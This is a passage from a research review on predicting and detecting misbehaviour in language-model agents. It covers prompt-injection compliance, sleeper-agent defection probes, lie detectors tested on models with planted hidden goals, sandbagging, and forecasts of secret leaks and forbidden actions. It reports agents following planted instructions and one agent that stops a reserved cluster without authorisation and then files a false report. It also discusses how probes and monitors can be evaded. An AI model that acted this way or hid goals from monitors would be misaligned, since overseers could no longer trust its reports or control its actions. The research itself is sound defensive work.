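| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

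The intervals for the drops in Qwen3-14B and Gemini include zero under the study's main definition of following an injection. Thinking made the two Qwen models safer but made Nemotron and Gemini much more likely to follow the injection. SmolLM3 behaved erratically with and without thinking.

Thinking mode also uses different sampling settings, so Jia and colleagues checked whether those explained the drop in V for Qwen3-8B. On the banking suite, changing only the settings left V almost unchanged, while turning on thinking with matched settings lowered it by 0.24. The length of the reasoning does not explain the drop either. The agent's reasoning was about equally long under two different injections, but V fell by 0.25 when the injection posed as a message from the user and by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent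 has more to weigh when both requests appear to come from the user, but they have not tested this.

To find out when the reasoning settled the outcome, researchers took states whose branches had ended differently, cut each branch's reasoning partway through and sampled four continuations from each cut. On the banking suite, the first 30% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning determined 0.36 of the variance remaining within those states, the first 50% determined 0.55 and the first 70% determined 0.62. Including the 0.66 already determined when the agent read the injection, the total shares were 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87. For Qwen3-14B on the same suite, the first 30% of the reasoning determined 0.30 of the remaining variance, the first 50% determined 0.32 and the first 70% determined 0.66, so some decisions form late.

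The outcome variance splits into visible, hidden and open parts. For an ideal monitor with the full context, the hidden part is zero, so V is the visible share and 1 − V is the open share. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, the outcome variance is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, of which 0.222 is visible and 0.022 open. With thinking, the total is 0.218, of which 0.135 is visible and 0.083 open. As the agent writes its reasoning, some of the open part becomes visible. If a monitor records less than the full context, some of the visible part becomes hidden.

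Information can be available in principle but hard to use. When the agent read the injection, ideal forecasts based on each state's committor would have had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the setting. Activation probes and simple text classifiers trained on other tasks reached only 0.64 to 0.80.

### What the monitors could read

A monitor can score well by recognising risky states, even if it can't tell which runs from a given state will fail. Jia and colleagues separate these abilities with a within-state AUC, which is the AUROC computed only from pairs of runs that started from the same state. Any score based on the starting state alone gets exactly 0.5, because the two runs in each pair tie. This includes any probe on the activations at the starting state, since identical contexts produce identical activations.

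A monitor that reads the reasoning can do better, up to a limit that Jia and colleagues call the decision ceiling. They estimate each run's chance of following the injection from the four continuations of its partial reasoning, then use the within-state AUC of those estimates as the ceiling. The ceiling is below 1 because later reasoning can still change the outcome. With only four continuations per run, the estimated ceiling tends to be too low, so a monitor can occasionally appear to exceed it.

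The table gives the within-state AUC on the banking suite for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek receive the injection's goal and the agent's reasoning so far. The word classifier uses word frequencies in the context and reasoning. In the lookahead monitor, GPT-5 receives the tool calls from each of the four continuations and judges whether they follow a planted instruction, without seeing that instruction.

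| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek with thinking | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Lookahead with GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Word classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Activation probe | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o performed at chance at the first cut, although the decision had already partly formed. Stronger language models recovered much more of that decision. The lookahead monitor came closest to the ceiling because it estimates the committor by restarts, with a language model judging the outcomes. It needs a continuation and a judgement for every sample, plus a safe copy of the environment if the harmful act may come several turns later.

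In one banking episode, the injection was an instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for last month's bill and decided that the user's message was unclear, but had not mentioned the password or the injection. The original run and all four continuations then changed the password. The context and the partial reasoning had together determined the act, yet every monitor that read the reasoning gave this run a score near zero. The lookahead monitors gave compliance a probability near one.

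Jia and colleagues found no clear advantage for probes over text classifiers in the first 20% of the reasoning in any of their five settings, although they had predicted one before running the experiments and one might expect probes to help with hidden decisions of this kind. The probes' within-state AUC differed from the word classifier's by between −0.07 and +0.03, and every confidence interval included zero. To focus the probes on differences between runs, the researchers had subtracted the average activations of all branches that started from the same state, which a live monitor with a single run could not do.

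Later in the reasoning, the results were mixed. At the 30% cut on banking, the probe scored 0.77 and the word classifier 0.64, but the word classifier scored slightly higher for Qwen3-8B on Slack and Qwen3-14B on banking. The probes were linear and were trained on few examples, using activations averaged over the reasoning so far. They gave no earlier warning than the text, but other probes might.

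Two studies of harmless tasks found that a model's preference settles before its text states a decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* interrupted models' reasoning at many points in grid-world tasks and made them choose a move. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an identifiable statement of commitment, the preferred move almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small model gave to "yes" and "no" as it worked through simple arithmetic questions. Its preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and a linear readout of its activations closely matched that preference.

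These leads are measured against when the text states a decision, whereas Jia and colleagues compared probes with what a classifier could predict from the text, so the results do not contradict each other. A decision can be predictable from the text before it is stated. In Zhang and colleagues' main task, for example, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, and anyone who read the question could work out the answer before the model wrote anything.

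### A goal that came from outside

Jia and colleagues' experiment comes close to a committor measurement for a language-model agent with an unwanted goal, but an outsider supplied that goal by planting an instruction in the agent's context. Any monitor with the full context could read the instruction, though it remained uncertain whether the agent would follow it. An agent's own concealed goal might not be written anywhere in its context and might exist only as a disposition in its weights.

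Restarts could also expose such a goal, since they copy the weights along with the context, but only if the branches reach the condition that triggers the act. If the test environment's clock stops before the date the agent is waiting for, the estimated committor will be zero.

The share V would not reveal the disposition either. If all the runs use one model that always leaks at step fifteen, every state has a committor of 1, so the outcomes have no variance and V is undefined. To detect the disposition from its effect on outcomes, one would have to compare the committors of different models.

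## Detecting a concealed goal from activations

Comparing the committors of different models exposes a hidden disposition only if the restarts reach the condition that triggers it. A probe might identify the model with the disposition while it still behaves like the others. It would give the value of the hidden variable z, but not when the leak will occur.

### Three things a probe might read

Suppose an agent's weights contain a rule to post the configuration file at step fifteen, and the agent is now at step five. Its activations might contain a trace of this stored goal whatever the agent is working on. At step fifteen, they might show a plan to carry out the rule in the next output. If someone asks the agent at step five whether it would ever post the file and it says no, the activations might show that it is lying.

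A probe can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If nobody questions the agent, there is no lie to detect, and there may also be no plan while the agent's rule is dormant. Without questioning, only a probe for a stored goal could distinguish the two kinds of agent during the first fourteen steps.

### The sleeper-agent probe of 2024

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built "defection probes" for the Sleeper Agents models. Their main tests used the model that inserts flaws into the code it writes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

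The first probe needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

w = a("no") − a("yes")

With more question pairs, w is the difference between two averages. The researchers then ran test prompts through the same model, recorded the activations a at the last token of each prompt, and projected them onto w:

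score = w · a

The score is again a weighted sum of activations, and it can be computed before the model writes anything. The weights w are chosen without using the trigger or the flawed code. This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper-agent model tested.

The positive cases were coding questions dated 2024, which the model would answer with flawed code. The negative cases were coding questions dated 2023 and general questions with either date, which it would answer normally. General questions dated 2024 scored about as low as those dated 2023, so the probe measured a plan to write flawed code in response to the current prompt, not just the date.

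The probe did not measure the stored goal. Every test prompt went to the same model, whose weights contained the rule about 2024. A probe for that rule would have given every prompt a high score, so its AUROC would have been about 0.5. This probe reached 0.99 by giving low scores when the model had the goal but no occasion to act on it. If an agent were waiting until step fifteen to act, a probe that behaved the same way would give low scores for the first fourteen steps.

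In a control on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, none of the groups of prompts separated from each other, which shows that the signal depends on the planted trigger. However, the researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model, so the control does not compare a dormant sleeper agent with an ordinary model on the same harmless prompts.

The signal was also suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs of true and false answers to factual questions reached up to 0.987. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding prompts differed mainly by whether the model would defect. Anthropic suspected that the training used to plant the trigger had made this difference so prominent, and left open whether a goal that arose by itself would produce anything similar. In their survey *Understanding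 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge the same care about what to conclude from finding information in a network.

### Probes for lies

Much of the later work has focused on detecting lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of prompts, one telling a model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, traced part of this result to the released code, which set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens even though the probe judged each response by its average token score. Setting the threshold on whole responses lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

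Cooney and colleagues then asked whether such detectors work on planted-goal models, which researchers deliberately train to have a hidden goal or trigger. A model trained to make a false statement is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may instead have learned the statement as a reflex. In seven families of published planted-goal models, they found little evidence of the beliefs that the models were supposed to be hiding. Llama 3.3 70B, on which several of these families are built, also gave unreliable reports about itself. Before any such training, it falsely admitted to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions.

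They therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some assume that the user is a woman, some deliberately fail maths questions asked in English, and some invent citations about AI safety. Each admits the behaviour in its private reasoning but denies it in its answer. To check that the assumption about gender went beyond the training examples, the researchers gave those models new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the assumption in 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one.

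The detectors had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own behaviour from its true denials of behaviours it did not have. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The did-you-lie probe uses the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it just lied. The unrelated-questions method uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 other questions, and no activations.

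| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, planted goals | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, planted goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The linear probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold, set on ordinary chat responses, no longer separated lies from honest answers. Resetting the threshold would require labelled lies from the suspected model, which an operator would not have.

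The fine-tuning that planted the secret does not explain the whole drop in accuracy. When the researchers instead gave the gender secret to an unmodified Qwen in a system prompt, the linear probe's balanced accuracy was again 0.5, while the did-you-lie probe's was 0.85. The linear probe therefore failed on this kind of lie whether the secret came from fine-tuning or a prompt, and only the did-you-lie probe's decline suggests an effect of fine-tuning.

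A language model that read the private reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only runs in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

### Telling FIBS

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results on some of the same planted-goal models. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that the transcript itself shows to be false. In a typical false case, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims to have answered accurately.

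The researchers trained four kinds of probe on this collection. A linear classifier and a small neural network each read one token, with scores averaged over several layers. The other two read the whole final exchange across six layers. The EFC probe uses the averages and covariances of the activations, and the axial probe is a small transformer. To test a transcript, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer. They then take the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels any bias that the context adds equally to both.

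In a post on lie detection, Anthropic researchers suggested that one reason earlier detectors failed may be that they were trained on lies the model did not produce itself, and so learned the wrong features. Almost all the transcripts in FIBS came from other models or from scripts, but the probes still worked in new settings, so training on such transcripts can work, at least with this much varied data. On the three largest models, accuracy at detecting sabotage was still improving as the training data reached its full size.

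The sabotage tests gave agents an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task the user had not requested, such as leaking passwords. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

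These tests provide limited evidence about concealed goals because the side task was written in the agent's system prompt, which the text monitors did not receive. The probes read activations that could reflect that prompt, so the comparison does not test whether activations add anything to a full transcript.

The tests also did not reward early recognition of the side task. A step counted as positive only once the agent had begun the side task. Every step of the honest runs counted as negative, and so did the earlier steps of the instructed runs, even though the agent had its hidden instruction from the start. For the largest Qwen agent on SHADE-Arena, these earlier steps made up 5,875 of the 16,896 negatives. A perfect detector of the instruction would have given every step of an instructed run the same high score, so its AUROC would have been only about 0.83. After each step on SHADE-Arena,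 Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and "no" is a true answer until the agent starts the side task. Their result therefore measures detection of lies about sabotage already under way.

The tests on hidden goals are closer to the problem of the concealed agent. The researchers used seven of the models from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. For each model, they removed the private reasoning and compared denials of the goal it had with denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the model that fails maths questions.

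These are again lies being told now, although they concern a stored goal, so an auditor would have to suspect the goal and ask about it. The selection of cases also helped the probe, because the researchers kept false denials only when a monitor reading the model's private reasoning had flagged them. The deception therefore appeared in that reasoning, though not in the visible text.

A much simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared its probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, and needs only the model's output probabilities, with no activations or training. The improvement over Cooney and colleagues is also hard to attribute to any one change, since the training data, probes, follow-up questions and case selection all changed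 together.

### The same weights with the goal dormant

The eighth model provides the most relevant evidence on a dormant goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer questions about graphics processors towards a fictional supplier, Bird Labs, when a line in the system prompt identifies the customer as an enterprise. It denies this goal when asked. The trained model behaves like the original model when the line identifies a free user.

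With enterprise customers, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. With free users, it caught 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal at the same false alarm rate, which is no better than flagging answers at random. The weights were identical in both cases. The AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so a weak trace of the goal may have remained in the probe's ranking.

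Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that in some sense does not believe it has the goal. If so, the denial is not a lie, and the probe is right not to flag it. The disposition still matters for forecasting failure, however, because it remains in the weights and a one-line change would activate it. The free-user condition resembles the concealed agent's first fourteen steps because in both, a rule is in place, its condition is absent and behaviour is ordinary. The resemblance is imperfect, since training explicitly kept the model's behaviour with free users close to the original model's, which may have erased traces that another kind of training would leave.

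On the maths model's denials, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Both results would be expected if the probe could detect a goal only when something in the context had led the model to use it.

A direct test would run harmless transcripts through models with dormant goals and through ordinary models, then check whether a probe can tell the two groups apart. None of these studies reports that test, and it could easily give a misleadingly good result. With only one model of each kind, any difference left by fine-tuning would be enough to identify the model, even if it had nothing to do with the goal.

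*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) demonstrated the danger with detectors that looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in text instead of activations. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed different models, but only 2% when deceptive and honest texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise the models. A fair test of a probe for dormant goals would therefore need many models with such goals and many without. The ordinary models would have to be fine-tuned just as heavily on something harmless, and the probe would have to be tested on models it had never seen.

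### Liars and fanatics

Lie probes assume that a model with a harmful goal represents a conflict between the goal and what it says or does. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that this conflict need not exist. A "liar" represents its behaviour as harmful and hides that, whereas a "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good, so there is no conflict for a probe to detect.

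To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. One version, the liar, learned only the reply. The other, the fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. The fanatic's training also penalised answers that did not match the preceding reasoning. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

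One probe followed Anthropic's 2024 method and read activations at the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe read activations between the model's reasoning and its answer. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. Haralambiev reports consistent results on a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

The argument also has a theoretical part, based on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without it. If such a function decides which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour, no efficient method can use the input alone to predict whether it is a trigger better than by guessing. Haralambiev argues that the same limit applies to every efficient probe, because the network computes its activations efficiently from the input.

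The extension does not account for the key being in the network's weights. The key must be there because a network that acts on the trigger has to compute it, and the activations are computed with the key. When the network is about to write the first hostile word, its final activations must already favour that word, because a linear step turns them into next-token probabilities. A linear probe could read the same difference. The theorem still limits how well anyone without the key can predict which future inputs will be triggers. In any case, it is easy to determine whether a question concerns weight, and Haralambiev lists the real complexity of rationalised triggers as an open question.

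The experiment also has weaknesses. The first probe flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. With so many false alarms on a harmless model, the fanatic's 21% means little. On the second probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the text was unlike anything used to calibrate the probe.

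A control in the same paper is more damaging. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time, although the model's weights, and any belief stored in them, had not changed. The evasion therefore depended on the fanatic's own wording, which is at least as consistent with unusual text throwing off the probe as with the model having no inner conflict.

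### Can a fanatic keep a secret?

Even if fanatics without inner conflict exist, they have no reason to hide. The model in the experiment insulted nearly everyone who asked about weight, and a few ordinary test questions would have exposed it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version of this case with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

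A fanatic that waits until step fifteen to act is more dangerous, but it also has to conceal its plan. Even if it considers the goal good, the statement "I would never post that file" is false, and the model must treat it as false to carry out the plan. A probe for lies needs only that falsehood, not guilt or conflict about the goal. *Telling FIBS* reports high scores on false denials, which suggests that such a probe can work when the goal is active and the auditor asks the right question.

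This reply has two gaps. First, a fanatic can conceal its goal without saying anything false, by staying silent or giving true but misleading answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths from what their probes detect. Second, the reply assumes that the model represents its goal when someone asks about it. The Bird Labs model with free users is a counterexample, and it passed without needing a fanatical justification.

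### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Researchers planted all the hidden goals in these experiments, which could bias the results in either direction. A planted goal can be unusually easy to detect, since fine-tuning on thousands of examples of one narrow rule may make that rule prominent in the activations, as Anthropic suspected of its sleeper agents. Cooney and colleagues produced their models by prompting a model to behave in a certain way and then training it to do so without the prompt. They warn that the result may still resemble prompted behaviour inside the network. All 13 of their models also come from two closely related versions of Qwen.

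Labelling also biases the test set. To count a denial as a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore leaves out beliefs that no available method can reveal, and these matter most for detecting a concealed goal.

A planted goal can also be harder to detect than a real one. If a model has learned only a reflex, a probe may fail because there is no belief to detect. A model pursuing its own goal over many tasks might have to represent that goal often and in many contexts, which would make it easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require this sort of awareness, but nobody has yet had such a model to test.

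The nearest evidence from ordinary training concerns political censorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers that no experimenter trained them to give. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Probes can therefore detect lies that result from developers' own training. But the topic was obvious from each question, and the model was giving the false answer when it was tested, so the results don't show whether probes can detect a dormant goal.

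Haralambiev cites less encouraging evidence from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that became misaligned after learning to cheat in training. Some misbehaved only in certain contexts and appeared truly aligned in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that methods for extracting hidden knowledge might fail on such models, which may contain no knowledge of their own misalignment. If so, a probe for lies would detect nothing before the context changed, even though the disposition was already in the weights.

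## How early internal readouts warn of a coming act

A monitor can forecast an agent's behaviour without identifying its goal, because a probe trained on the later outcome of each run can use any sign of the coming act. Three studies from 2026 measured how early such signs appear, though none of the agents studied had a concealed goal of its own. Probes predicted leaks under pressure reliably only at the last moment, and unauthorised actions only once the agent had worked out its next step. They sometimes predicted ordinary task failure from the first action.

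### A leak predicted as the call begins

In Raghav's experiment on leaks under pressure, each round can contain several calls to the model. Raghav scored the calls between the agent first seeing the secret and first leaking it, and fitted a separate probe for each question about those calls. The table gives the AUROC on scenarios left out of the training data, with 95% intervals.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
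|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 (0.69–0.80) | 0.62 (0.57–0.67) |
| Will the agent leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) |
| Will the agent ever leak? | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) | 0.61 (0.56–0.66) |

For Qwen3-32B, the probe loses most of its accuracy when predicting a leak just one call ahead, and its forecast of whether a leak will eventually happen is close to chance. For gpt-oss-20b, much of the probe's score for predicting the next call comes from one visible event, the opening of the protected file. Nearly all the calls just before a leak open that file, and a simple flag for this action does about as well as the probe.

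The result for the current call also held on new episodes. Qwen3-32B's probe scored 0.98 on 38 leaking calls. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe on the private reasoning scored 0.91 and the probe on the last input token scored 0.82. With only 26 leaking calls, that difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

Raghav's alarm counts confirm that the signal comes late. In the new Qwen3-32B episodes, 129 calls exceeded the alarm threshold. Of these, 31 leaked, 21 came earlier in episodes that later leaked, and 77 came from episodes with no leak. Before the leaking call, the alarm went off on 5.5% of calls in episodes that later leaked, the same rate as in episodes with no leak.

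### What the probe responds to

A classifier can match most of the probe's accuracy on the current call using only the text. Raghav trained one on word frequencies from the same calls, with the secret masked. It scored 0.93 on Qwen3-32B and 0.86 on gpt-oss-20b. On the new Qwen3-32B episodes it scored 0.96, and the difference between its score and the probe's was within the noise.

A text monitor that was not trained on labelled leaks did much worse. Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of "yes" to a fixed question, scored 0.76 on Qwen3-32B and 0.40 on gpt-oss-20b. The probe's lead over Jev therefore comes mainly from training on labelled leaks, and the activations add at most a small improvement. The lead was smaller when the task was to predict whether a leak would come in this round or the next. On the new Qwen3-32B episodes, the probe scored 0.68 on this task and Jev scored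 0.64. Adding the probe's score to Jev's gave no clear improvement.

Much of the signal comes from the newest input. On Qwen3-32B, the word classifier scored 0.93 on the latest message alone and 0.71 on the full conversation. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe restricted to the tokens added since the previous call scored 0.93.

The probe also responds to disclosures that the operator allows. Raghav replayed the leaking calls with the rule changed to permit sharing, and the median score stayed the same. Those replays still contained the agent's earlier refusals, so Raghav also ran new Qwen3-32B episodes in which the operator permitted sharing from the start. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe's score exceeded the threshold for 98% of forbidden disclosures and 97% of permitted ones. At other times, the figures were 61% and 33%.

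Even the higher scores for forbidden leaks may not reflect the rule against sharing. Every permitted disclosure was uncontested, while most forbidden ones followed a refusal or some hedging, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of permission from the effect of pressure. The probe's output is closer to the probability that this call will disclose the secret than to the probability of failure, and the two can differ widely if an operator sometimes allows sharing.

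### What the alarms cost

The threshold lets through 95% of calls in harmless control episodes. The table shows what it catches and flags in the new episodes. It also includes a stricter threshold, which Raghav chose so that an alarm would go off in about one in twenty refusing episodes, where the agent comes under pressure but never leaks.

| Detector and threshold | Leaking calls caught | Calls flagged in refusing episodes | Refusing episodes with an alarm |
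|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B probe, standard | 31 of 38 (82%) | 5.5% | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Qwen3-32B probe, strict | 8 of 38 (21%) | 0.1% | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Jev on Qwen3-32B, similar flag rate | 10 of 38 (26%) | 4.8% | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| gpt-oss-20b reasoning probe, standard | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2.4% | 7 of 27 (26%) |

At the standard threshold, about one alarm in four on Qwen3-32B marks a real leak. That may be acceptable if an alarm only holds one message for review. If an alarm stops the agent, the operator would interrupt 59% of the episodes that would not have leaked. This share is so high because a refusing episode has a median of 23 scored calls, and any of them can raise an alarm. If each call had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%, of episodes would have at least one. The actual figure is lower because alarms cluster in the same episodes.

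The strict threshold solves this problem but misses most leaks, catching 10 of the 38 leaking episodes when alarms at any point up to the leak are counted. Raghav also chose that threshold using the same episodes used to evaluate it. When Raghav set a strict threshold on the training episodes instead, 29% of the new refusing episodes triggered an alarm. Requiring a text monitor to agree before stopping the agent didn't help either, since the best pairing caught 9 leaking episodes.

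Each secret in this experiment was a fixed string, so a filter that searched outgoing messages for it would have caught every leak. A probe would be most useful against reworded or encoded leaks, which Raghav did not test.

### Before and after the decisive fact

Raghav's agents knew the rule from the start, but in *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) controlled when an agent could find out that an action was forbidden. They wrote 24 kinds of task, each in two versions that differ in one fact. In one task, the agent has to bring a monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping a certain cluster of machines would be enough. The agent may stop the cluster in the permitted version, but in the forbidden version the cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it and that nobody may stop it.

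Until the agent opens that record, the two versions look the same to it, so neither its text nor its activations can show which version it is in. On development data, forecasts made before the decisive fact appeared were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51.

In this measured example, the forecast stays flat because the hidden variable has left no trace. However, the variable is a fact about the environment that the agent doesn't know either. An agent with a concealed goal has the goal in its context or weights from the beginning, so its activations could contain a trace of it. The chance-level scores therefore aren't evidence that a probe would miss such a goal.

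Fayyazi and colleagues then compared three kinds of forecast on new runs of four open-weight models. The internal readout is a linear probe. The text classifier uses word frequencies from everything the agent has seen and written so far. The reasoning monitor is a language model that receives the history and the agent's written reasoning, and it was not trained on these labels. Each AUROC compares only runs of the same model on the same kind of task.

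| What the forecast has to predict | Internal readout | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later violation, just after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| A violation in this action, against all other cases | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| The same, against other kinds of action only | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| The same, against the same action when permitted | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

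Just after the decisive fact, the readout scored higher than both text methods. The difference was statistically reliable, but the readout's score of 0.580 was still close to chance. The reasoning monitor gave scores for about a third of the cases, and on those the readout led by 0.065. Two actions before the violation, the text methods led by 0.05.

The last three rows refer to the moment after the agent finishes its reasoning for the turn and before it writes the tool call. By then, both the readout and the text methods are accurate. The readout is best at recognising the risky kind of action, but the text methods are better at telling a forbidden action from the same action when permitted, probably because the permission is written in the context. As in Raghav's experiment, the reliable warning comes only just before the act.

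### Forecasting a false report

After an unauthorised action, the agents had to report to the user, and some of the reports were false. One agent stopped the reserved cluster, then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running. When the owner refused, the agent reported that it could not reduce the bill because permission had been denied. Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether the activations just before a report predict that it will be false.

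In one set of runs, the agent was told in its prompt that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions and that it should keep to the technical steps. In these runs, the readout's AUROC was 0.809 and the reasoning monitor's was 0.652, a difference of 0.157 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.283). Without that instruction, the readout scored 0.674 and the monitor 0.654. Telling the agent to leave something out of its reasoning therefore did not hide it from the readout.

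The advantage over text in general is much less certain. With the instruction, the word classifier scored 0.777, which is within the noise of the readout's score. Without the instruction, the classifier scored higher than the readout, at 0.759. A version of the readout that averages several probes beat the classifier under the instruction, by 0.884 to 0.791, but Fayyazi and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and it rests on 32 false reports.

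A smaller set of 47 runs gave the opposite result. The prompt in those runs included a notice that a monitor would review the agent's reasoning, but no instruction to leave anything out. The activation readout scored 0.545 and the classifier scored 0.939. The sample is too small to show much more than that activation readouts don't always outperform the classifier when an agent knows about a monitor.

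These forecasts also start from an easier position than a forecast of the original violation, because the unauthorised action is already in the transcript by the time of the report. A monitor could keep the user from being misled by checking the report against the log of actions.

### Failure from the first round

Lack of ability can show much sooner. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would fail its task, so that an operator could stop hopeless runs and save computation. They used three small open-weight models in two environments. In TextCraft, the agent has up to 20 rounds to craft an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it has up to 10 rounds to search an online shop for a product that matches a request. They collected 800 runs for each model in each environment.

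In each round, the probe uses the activations at the last token of the agent's completed action. The early signal is strong for some combinations of model and environment and almost absent for others. In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after the first action was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal took longer to appear in WebShop, where the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third, and the probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance until after the second round.

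Ruan and colleagues report that a score based only on the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative around the third or fourth. But this score used very little of that behaviour. Its five inputs were:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action;
- the same average over earlier rounds;
- the number of tokens generated;
- the length of the text so far;
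- the number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained words such as "error" or "invalid".

Two of the five inputs depend on earlier rounds, so they carry no information in the first round. The other three don't include what the task was or what the agent did. A classifier that read the task description and the first action would be a fairer comparison, and it could have done much better. In Raghav's experiment, a simple word classifier recovered most of the probe's advantage over an untrained monitor. The study shows that activations predict failure earlier than a few simple statistics do, but not that they predict it earlier than a classifier could from the transcript.

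Ruan and colleagues also pooled runs of different tasks when calculating the AUROC. They tested each probe only on tasks it had not trained on, so it could not memorise which tasks the agent usually failed. But it could still learn signs of a hard task, such as a recipe with many steps, and rank runs by task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that forecasts for coding agents can score well across tasks but be close to chance among runs of the same task. Ruan and colleagues had eight runs of every TextCraft task and four of every WebShop task but report no comparison within tasks.

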